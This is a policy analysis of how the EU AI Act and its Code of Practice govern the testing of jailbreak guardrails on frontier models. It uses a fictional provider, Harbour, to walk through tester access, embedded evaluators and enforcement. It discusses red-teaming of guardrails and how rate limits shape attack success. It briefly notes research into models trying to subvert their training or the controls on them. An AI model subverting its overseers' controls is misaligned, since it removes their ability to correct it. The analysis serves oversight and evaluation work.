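CSET's *Translation Snapshot* concludes that China's standards for generative AI mainly reflect the leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The EU would have no reason to copy the list of risks, but the standard is more useful as a technical example. It shows that a government can specify sample sizes, coverage rules and paired thresholds, and that a provider can satisfy all of them without being tested against a serious attack.

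### Disclosure in California and New York

California and New York require companies to publish information rather than meet a pass mark. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations, and use third parties to assess whether those mitigations work. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part.

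New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols, but neither prescribes a set of attacks to test with or a refusal rate to meet.

These laws give the public more to read than the EU does in one respect, since developers in the EU send the full Model Report to the AI Office, not the public. But they let each developer describe its mitigations in its own terms. One company could report the hours its testers needed to find a jailbreak, and another the share of known jailbreaks it blocks. Even if both figures were accurate, a reader couldn't tell which company had the stronger guardrails.

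### What a pass mark would gain and lose

A pass mark would give providers certainty. Harbour can currently spend months strengthening its filters and still not know whether the AI Office will regard them as "sufficiently robust". With a fixed test and a published threshold, it could find out before release. Smaller companies would benefit most, because they have fewer lawyers and safety researchers to build their own argument.

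A fixed method and pass mark would give regulators a common scale. FAR.AI points out that developers have usually compared each model's guardrails with those of their previous model, which shows whether a company has improved but not whether its guardrails are good. A regulator could also act more quickly on a failed test than on a disputed argument, since the provider would have known the threshold in advance.

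Two providers can meet the same pass mark and pose very different risks. Suppose the pass mark allows 1% of attacks to succeed, and a provider with that rate has one harmful event every ten years. A second provider has the same rate but a more popular and more capable model. If the second provider faces 100 times as many serious attempts, and each success is ten times as likely to lead to harm, it would have 100 harmful events a year.

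A committee could set stricter pass marks for more dangerous models, but it would still have to estimate how many people will try to misuse each kind of model and how much damage they could do. A safety case contains the same uncertain estimates. Providers and regulators would find them harder to question once a committee had built them into a single number.

An outdated harmonised standard is a greater problem than an outdated ordinary benchmark, which nobody has to give much weight. A standard with a reference in the Official Journal would continue to give providers a presumption of compliance until the EU withdrew or replaced it. If experts chose the attacks in 2027 and the standard appeared in 2030, providers could pass by blocking techniques that attackers no longer used, and the AI Office would have to prove that this was not enough.

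A provider can train to the test without being dishonest. If the official test reveals a weakness in its guardrails, the provider ought to repair it, and the score will improve. But the score may rise far more than the guardrails' resistance to other attacks. Vanschoren warns that without measures against gaming, providers could manipulate results and make them useless for regulation.

Keeping some of the questions secret would help. AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, uses a mix of public and private prompts for this reason. Suppose a model refuses 99% of 300 public questions but only 88% of 300 private ones of similar difficulty. A difference that large would very rarely occur by chance, so the regulator could suspect that the developer had trained on the public questions. But a provider that runs the model on its own servers can record the private questions during the first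 test, so the testers would have to keep replacing them.

A pass mark can also weaken the incentive to improve. If the limit is 1% and Harbour's rate is 0.9%, Harbour gains no legal benefit from spending more on its guardrails, even if it could reach 0.1% cheaply. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques keeps some pressure on companies that are already doing well.

These objections are much weaker against a minimum standard that uses only known attacks than against a pass mark that certifies a model as safe. If a widely available jailbreak works on Harbour's model, the age of the technique makes the failure worse, because Harbour had plenty of time to prevent it. Training to the test is also less of a concern, because the regulator wants developers to block those attacks. A fixed test is therefore a better basis for rejecting a model's guardrails than for approving them.

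### Standardising the method and leaving the attacks open

A standard could fix only the parts of a guardrail test that go out of date slowly. The definition of a wrongful refusal will probably still be useful in five years, but a list of effective jailbreaks may be out of date within five months, so the standard could leave the list unspecified.

| Part of the test | Should a standard fix it? | Reason |
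|---|---|---|
| What the provider must report | Yes | It ages slowly and makes gaps visible |
| How to count successes, uncertainty and wrongful refusals | Yes | Results are hard to compare otherwise |
| A minimum set of known attacks | Yes, through a list that experts update often | Failure shows a weakness that the provider could have prevented |
| New attacks by skilled testers | Only the minimum skill, time and access | Testers must be free to adapt |
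| The acceptable level of risk | No | It depends on the model, its users and how it is released |

GovAI recommends a similar approach for biological misuse. Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each type of biological risk, and how often they wrongly refuse requests. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once someone has done so. Developers would specify how their safeguards must become stronger as a model becomes more useful for causing biological harm, and how they will reassess them after new findings, rather than rely on one permanent threshold.

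*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from FAR.AI, says that companies should report safety evaluations from before and after they apply mitigations. Signatories to the Code of Practice already have to give the AI Office estimates of risk before and after mitigation. A standard could make the two sets of results comparable by requiring both tests to use the same tasks, grading and version of the underlying model.

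If testers choose their own attacks, a guardrail may score better only because the testers were less inventive. Requiring a minimum number of hours does not solve this problem, because a beginner may find less in 200 hours than an expert finds in ten. The standard could require testers to prove their skill first, for example by breaking a reference model with known weaknesses. If they could not find those weaknesses, their failure to break Harbour's guardrails would be weak evidence that the guardrails work.

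Frequent updates would also be difficult to fit into EU procedure. The Commission reviews a standard before giving it legal effect, but it could hardly fully review a list of attacks that changed every month. If the standard referred to an outside list, whoever maintained the list could change what providers had to do without that review. One solution would be to attach the presumption of conformity only to the stable rules on method and reporting, and use the changing list as evidence with no special legal status.

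The middle course would leave providers with less certainty than they want. Harbour could be confident that it had tested and reported properly, but it would still have to justify releasing the model. That division of work seems reasonable, since experts can agree on how to count successful attacks without agreeing on how many a society should accept. It also means the most useful part of a standard need not wait until 2030. The AI Office could include common reporting rules in an update to the Code, although following them would not bring the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

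## Who runs the tests and what access they get

Common reporting rules would make guardrail tests easier to compare, but the results would still depend on who attacked the guardrails and what access they had. A provider's own staff know the system best, but they have an interest in a good result. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports Rumman Chowdhury's complaint that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". OpenAI similarly says it uses outside assessors to protect against "self-confirmation".

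The Code requires signatories to use qualified outsiders as well as their own teams to test models. The Commission can also test a model, but only in certain circumstances.

### Testers before a release

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires teams that evaluate a model before release to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing. Harbour, the invented provider with a dangerous cyber model, would need people who can evaluate language models and people who know how criminals break into networks. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of suitable qualifications: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having developed an established evaluation method; or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

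Someone could have any of these qualifications without ever having tried to break a guardrail. The list is only indicative, so Harbour could also hire a talented jailbreaker with no degree, and probably should if the rest of its team are network specialists.

The provider must give the team:

- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations;
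- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results;
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, for which the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

For a strong guardrail, 20 business days may be too short to learn how strong it is. Five people working eight hours a day would put in 800 hours over that period, and Harbour's team would have to spend part of that time preparing tests and analysing results. AISI often needed only a few hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6, but Fable 5's testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

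Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own teams. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk, experience of model evaluation and secure ways of handling information. If they will see trade secrets, they must agree to protect them. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, as it does for its own team.

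Harbour could go without outside evaluators if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, and justify the exception in its Model Report.

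A provider should find it hard to claim that it couldn't find qualified evaluators for well-studied risks, since experts from 19 organisations attended a single AI Office workshop on the subject in July 2026. But qualified evaluators may turn down the work if a provider offers too little time or demands too much secrecy. The AI Office would therefore need to see the terms Harbour offered, as well as proof that it had advertised.

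### Testers after a release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model once it is on the market. This access covers the most capable released version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest mitigations. Signatories can provide it through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, and they must publish their criteria for selecting applicants. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are also exempt from this requirement.

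The measure also forbids "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing their findings. Without that protection, a provider could close a tester's account or sue for breach of its terms of use, which often forbid trying to bypass the guardrails. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

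Under that procedure, the provider can delay publication by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. It can insist on a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Six weeks would often be enough for a company like Harbour to fix the weakness, since Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. An open-weight developer such as Commons cannot repair the copies people have downloaded, so it could argue that publishing a jailbreak would be dangerous for years. The public might then never learn of the weakness, so it is more important that the AI Office learns of it.

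The Code's protection seems to cover only evaluators the provider has accepted. A student who jailbreaks the public chatbot without applying first may not be protected, even if the finding is useful.

### Access that guardrail tests need

Both provisions refer to the model version with the fewest mitigations, which is the main target of a capability evaluation. Guardrail testers need this version too, but mostly as a baseline for checking whether an attack failed because of the guardrails or because the model lacked the skill.

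A guardrail test mainly targets the protected product, with the filters, system prompt and monitoring that customers encounter. Neither provision mentions filters, but Appendix 3.4 requires adequate access for all the evaluations in Appendix 3, which include testing mitigations under attack. A provider that relied on its filters but gave testers only the bare model would therefore not meet this requirement.

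If a provider bans or blocks its testers' accounts, its guardrail can pass a test that it would fail with more attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past Harbour's guardrails, and attempts are independent. If Harbour blocks a tester after 20 suspicious messages each day, the tester can make 400 attempts in 20 days and has about a 33% chance of at least one success. A tester who can send 200 a day has a 98% chance over the same period.

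Account bans are a guardrail, so testers should not ignore them. The provider can use the method of Clymer and colleagues, in which testers keep their accounts and the developer counts the time they would have lost to a ban.

Testers also need to know why an attempt failed. They find weak points faster if they can see how each filter scored a message, but the hours they spend then become a less reliable measure of the effort a real attack would take. Harbour could use one team with inside information to find as many weaknesses as possible, and another that sees only what a normal customer sees to estimate how long an outsider would take.

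The Code's confidentiality rules are hard to apply to guardrail tests. Before release, a signatory may not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. This stops a provider from watching an attack develop and blocking it before the test ends. But input filters have to analyse inputs, and account monitoring has to store them. Evaluators will have to permit this automated processing while keeping the provider's engineers away from the records until testing ends.

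After release, the provider may use evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it needs their permission to train its models on the test inputs or outputs. Evaluators have good reason to give permission, because jailbreaks are often useful for training models to refuse better.

Findings from guardrail tests need more protection than most test results because a working jailbreak can be copied and used the same day. A report that a model succeeded in 12 out of 12 attacks on a practice network gives criminals little practical help by comparison. Outside testers could publish the number of jailbreaks, the effort involved and the subjects affected, but send the exact inputs only to the provider and the AI Office.

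### Scoring the evaluators

The Code lets providers choose their own outside evaluators, so a company that wants an easy test could pick a weak evaluator. The company must explain its choice in the Model Report, but the AI Office needs some way to judge that explanation.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited organisations and individuals with experience evaluating general-purpose models, or a strong record in AI governance, to discuss the requirements. The office selected 20 organisations and presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026.

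According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report in October, evaluators should have expertise in the risk, the skills to assess it, and independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. These criteria closely follow the Code. The document adds that the AI Office would grade how well each evaluator meets them, though the Office refers to communicating only "(parts of)" the grading system.

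Participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. Their advice is useful because they know the work, but some may later be scored under the system and would benefit from lenient criteria. The AI Office has replied to their points and says its views may change as the field develops.

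Financial independence is hard to define because someone has to pay for the tests. If any fee from the provider counted as dependence, Harbour could use only volunteers, charities and public bodies. A more workable rule might be based on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one provider. Losing the contract would hurt a firm that earns 60% of its revenue from Harbour far more than one that earns 5%.

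If the office averages its scores, an evaluator with 10 out of 10 for expertise and 2 for independence will rank equal to one with 6 for both. But the first may be too close to the provider for anyone to trust a finding of no problems. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent high expertise from making up for low independence.

### The Commission's own tests

The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, after consulting the AI Board, so it does not have to rely on evaluators the provider chose. It can do this to check compliance if the information it requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

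If Harbour reported that testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, the AI Office would normally ask for the supporting records first. It could also open a "structured dialogue" about Harbour's internal testing and safeguards. If it still could not tell whether Harbour had complied, the office could run its own attacks on the guardrails. Harbour would have to cooperate or risk a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what access the Commission can demand. It may include:

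- use of the model through an API or the provider's internal tools;
- the source code and the model's weights (its parameters);
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it;
- everything the provider's own employees can access, and possibly more.

Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose. The Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline, and can set minimum speeds so that slow connections don't delay the work. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. In a guardrail test, this requirement should rule out account bans and tight message limits.

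Article 92 probably lets the Commission test filters that the provider runs itself, although a provider might object that the article covers models and that filters belong to the systems built around them. The Commission can demand access to the hosting infrastructure, and Article 92 mentions "internal safeguards" as a subject for the structured dialogue. The Commission would also learn little about the risk to the public by testing without the filters.

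The Commission can require the provider to disable any logging that would record its access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With logging off, Harbour could not read the Commission's attacks and block them during the evaluation. But a monitoring system that relies on logs would stop working, so the Commission would have to test it separately with logging on.

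The Commission can appoint independent experts for work it cannot do alone. It can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. According to Agence Europe, the panel has up to 60 members, who cannot work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term.

When judging other experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider their contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission could still appoint a firm that Harbour's rival had paid for tests six months earlier.

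Providers can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission can remove the expert on that basis only if an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This makes it harder for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to the evaluator. The Commission can also end an appointment if changed circumstances raise serious doubts about the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to keep information secure.

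The scoring system does not cover these experts, so the AI Office could accept a firm as Harbour's external evaluator but decline to appoint it for the Commission's own tests. That is reasonable, because an expert who acts for the regulator may have to prove a case against the company.

The AI Office has some testing experience. In the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the office describes itself as one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, so it is only modest evidence that the office could get past a well-defended product's guardrails.

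### Testers inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. The AI Office calls it "embedded evaluation" when qualified outsiders have employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to its internal AI tools, along with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

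Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. An early example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not guardrails. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves.

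OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models and review selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request.

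Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the devices and must approve the staff. Transluce controls the text of its report and can state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version of the report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

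Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. Apollo, too, can publicly explain the limits on its work.

| Testers | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Redactions, but no veto; METR can disclose whether they mattered |
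| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and records for six weeks | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed parts of development for four months | Redactions and requests for delay, but freedom to explain the limits |
| Evaluators under Measure 3.5 of the Code | Released models, including the version with the fewest mitigations | Usually a delay of at most 30 business days |
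| The Commission under Article 92 | Up to employee level or beyond | EU rules on business secrets and confidentiality |

OpenAI's terms for outside testers have become more open. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that outside testers needed its approval to publish results from pre-release red-teaming. It also had the final say over what its system cards reported about their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication.

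OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

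For guardrail testing, the pilots are more useful as examples of access terms than as evidence. The Transluce and Apollo projects concern the model's own conduct, and neither is designed to test whether a user can jailbreak it. But a similar arrangement could work well for guardrails. An evaluator inside Harbour could compare the tested filters with those in the product and check how quickly the company had fixed earlier jailbreaks. Harbour's safety case depends heavily on that speed, which an outsider with only API access cannot measure directly.

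The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access embedded evaluators should have, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay their reports, and whether a report should say how redactions affect its conclusions. It also asks whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period, since people who work beside a company's staff for months may adopt the company's views.

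### Independence against expertise, secrecy and cost

Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

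The strongest objection to embedded evaluators is that they lack authority. They are present by invitation, so they cannot stop a release and may lose access after an unwelcome report. In the EU, they do not need the power to stop a release, because the AI Office can act on their findings. But the Code requires only adequate access for outside evaluators, so a signatory could end an embedded programme and still meet its commitments.

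The objection about personal ties is harder to resolve, because excluding everyone who has them would leave few experienced testers. Even Transluce's unpaid pilot is a contractual relationship, which the Commission would have to consider before appointing Transluce as an expert. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

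How much independence a tester needs depends partly on the result. The AI Office can check a reported jailbreak by replaying it, so it should accept such reports from almost anyone, whether they work for Harbour, a rival or neither. Because it cannot check a clean result in the same way, it should reserve its strictest independence requirements for evaluators who report that the guardrails held.

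Confidentiality is easier to reconcile with independence if the regulator sees more than the public. A provider has good reason to leave working jailbreaks out of a published report, but that doesn't justify withholding them from the AI Office. The Code could be clearer on this. Signatories must submit their Model Report without redactions, but they must include outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A provider could therefore sign a strict agreement with an evaluator and later cite it as a reason for sending the AI Office less. The AI Office could reduce this problem by expecting every such agreement to let evaluators send the Office their full findings.

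More thorough testing also costs more. At a hypothetical rate of €1,500 a day, five outside specialists working for 20 business days would cost €150,000. Covering all four of the Code's specified risks this way would cost €600,000, not including computing and engineering support. A company that can train a frontier model can probably afford that for a major release, but a smaller provider may struggle. The AI Office and the Commission's research service have studied how evaluations can give meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026).

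A second team may be worth paying for when a release depends heavily on guardrails. If each team has a 60% chance of finding a serious weakness and they work independently, one team misses it 40% of the time, and both miss it 16% of the time. The gain is smaller if both teams use the same techniques, so Harbour would do better to hire people with different backgrounds. Meadow, whose model is too weak to need strong guardrails, could spend the money on a better capability evaluation.

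## How the Commission can use guardrail evidence

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), request measures from the provider (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). An implementing regulation setting out the procedure for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

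The Commission has not yet published a decision that settles what guardrail evidence is enough, so the case below applies the written rules to Harbour, the fictional provider with a dangerous cyber model.

### From a reported jailbreak to a structured dialogue

Harbour, which has signed the Code, releases its model because testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak. A security researcher then finds one in 20 minutes by adapting an idea that was posted on a public forum months before the release. The jailbreak works on most of the cyber requests the researcher tries.

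The researcher can report this to the AI Office, which has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler. The Act's scientific panel can also send the office an alert if a simple majority of its members agree. A third of the members can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the office may refuse (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

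If the researcher supplies the exact inputs, the AI Office can replay them on the public chatbot. If the replay succeeds, the office has to find out whether Harbour's reasons for releasing the model still hold. A successful replay would not in itself prove that Harbour broke the law, because the Code's safety margins allow for some circumvention.

The idea behind the technique was public before the release, so Harbour's testers should probably have tried it, and the jailbreak is evidence that they tested too little. If someone had invented the technique after the release, the jailbreak would be better evidence of how well Harbour watches for new attacks than of how well it tested.

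The office might begin with a structured dialogue, in which it discusses the problem with Harbour before using stronger powers and neither side has to prove anything yet. Harbour could show that it blocked the jailbreak within two days and that only four accounts in its logs used it. This would be a good reason to go no further, if Harbour's monitoring is reliable. Even an invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine.

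### Records the AI Office can request

If the dialogue leaves doubts, the Commission can send a request under Article 91. It has to state the purpose, the information it needs and a deadline. Harbour then has to answer correctly and completely. For guardrails, the most useful records would probably be these:

| Record | What it could show about Harbour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs | Whether testers tried the forum technique, and how many distinct ideas they used | No evidence about techniques nobody tried |
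| Random samples of test inputs and outputs | Whether graders counted harmful answers as refusals | A small sample can miss rare successes |
| Version history of the filters | Whether the filters in the test were stronger than those in the product | Useless if nobody recorded which version the testers attacked |
| Monitoring logs | How many accounts used the jailbreak, and how soon Harbour blocked it | Undetected misuse is missing |
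| Incident reports | Which guardrails failed in a real case, and on what inputs | The duty covers only serious incidents |

A Model Report may contain only five random samples from each evaluation. Five are enough to show what the test looked like, but the office would need many more to check the reported success rate. If 5% of the attacks in a test succeeded, there is a 77% chance that five random samples would include no successful attack. With 100 samples, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

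A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine even if the guardrails were adequate. Suppose one of Harbour's testers had warned in writing about the forum technique before release, and Harbour left the warning out of its reply. It could be easier for the Commission to prove the omission than to prove that the guardrails were inadequate, because it would only have to compare the reply with the warning.

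Incident reports are potentially the best evidence of how guardrails fail in practice. If a customer used the jailbreak to disable a hospital's computers, Harbour would have to report the incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". Measure 9.2 of the Code would require the report to include the inputs and any mitigations the customer got around. The AI Office could then see which layer failed against a real attacker, which no laboratory test can show.

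A jailbreak that causes no known harm may not qualify as a serious incident, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The AI Office should therefore not treat a lack of reports as evidence that guardrails are working. A report also gives the company's own explanation of what went wrong, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent external investigation.

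### Evaluation and requested measures

If Harbour's records do not settle the matter, the Commission can test the model under Article 92. If its experts attack the repaired product and after 12 hours find another jailbreak based on the same idea, that would suggest Harbour blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

The Commission can now use Harbour's own safety case against it. Harbour assumed 1,000 would-be misusers a year. If 20% of them persisted for 12 hours and monitoring still stopped 80% of those, 40 people would get through. That exceeds Harbour's own limit of 30, so the Commission could argue that the risk was unacceptable without setting its own threshold. Harbour could still dispute the 20%, which is a guess, and offer better evidence of how long misusers persist.

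Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. The Commission must justify that concern. A jailbreak alone would not be enough, because the jailbroken model might be harmless, so the Commission would also rely on Harbour's capability result. Together, the two results show that the public can get past the guardrails and that the model behind them has dangerous capabilities.

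The Commission could then ask Harbour to strengthen its filters or to limit the cyber features to vetted customers. Article 93 also allows the Commission to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that these stronger measures were for "extreme cases", as Cornelißen reports. These measures would have less effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

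Harbour can avoid an imposed measure by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. A promise to "improve robustness" would be hard to enforce, but both sides could measure whether Harbour kept a promise to block any shared jailbreak within seven days and send the AI Office the dates each month.

### Interim measures

If an evaluation lasts the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days and the provider then has 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, the process would take about seven weeks, even with no delay in between. People could do a lot of damage with a shared jailbreak in that time.

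In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far appears to show one.

Guardrail evidence could be especially useful here, because officials can repeat a jailbreak in minutes. They would still need some sign that Harbour had broken its duties, such as a Model Report that included no tests of publicly known jailbreak techniques. Harbour's best reply would be proof that it had already fixed the weakness, which would make the case less urgent, but that reply would fail if the Commission's next jailbreak attempt succeeded.

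### Preliminary findings and a fine

Before it can fine Harbour, the Commission has to open proceedings, send Harbour its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, but annexes that serve only as evidence do not count, so Harbour could attach its full test logs. The Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives after the deadline, although Harbour can ask for an extension beforehand. Three weeks is very little time to organise a new guardrail test, so Harbour would have to rely mostly on tests it had already done.

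Harbour can also see the Commission's file at this stage. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted versions, and the Commission can withhold some documents even from them in exceptional circumstances. If the evidence included a jailbreak from another company's confidential tests, Harbour would need enough detail to check that the attack worked, but the other company might not want its methods disclosed.

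The Commission must then show that Harbour infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. Because the fine is for breaching the Act, proving that Harbour broke a promise under the Code is not enough. The Commission would have to argue, for example, that a proper risk assessment under Article 55 had to include tests of techniques that were already public. The forum post and any internal warning would support a finding of negligence. Harbour would have a stronger defence if the technique was new and no competent tester had thought of it.

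The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Harbour had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which can be much more than 3% of its turnover. Harbour's commitments under the Code may reduce the fine.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings. It can reopen them if a measure proves ineffective, if Harbour breaks a binding commitment, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. A new jailbreak could be evidence for any of these grounds, so closing the case would not mean that the Commission had certified Harbour's guardrails as good enough.

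The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. An information request, a request for access or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. Signatories must keep their records for ten years, which roughly matches that maximum.

### Practice since August 2026

At a meeting of the Code's Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026, before its enforcement powers started, the AI Office described how data on the use and behaviour of released models could support monitoring and risk assessment. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, such data could complement evaluations done before release. For guardrails, the data could help detect shared jailbreaks that a provider's testers had missed.

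The taskforce also discussed clauses that let a provider change its approach to safety when competitors release capable but possibly unsafe models. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A provider would therefore struggle to defend weak guardrails just by pointing to a rival with weaker ones.

The first formal information requests followed on 24 August. Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In an interview that week, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, how companies respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande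 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Several of these subjects affect guardrail testing, but Virkkunen did not mention attack success rates or a required level of robustness. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions, and said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

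Few officials are available to examine the answers. Earlier in 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit using the new powers at 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38. Assigning five people to test one company's guardrails for a month would occupy about one in seven of the 36-person unit. The office can hire experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, but it will probably have to rely on providers' own records in most cases.

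*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. In September the company also announced an internal framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour faster. The AI Office can check these statements, but they are not evidence that a particular guardrail works.

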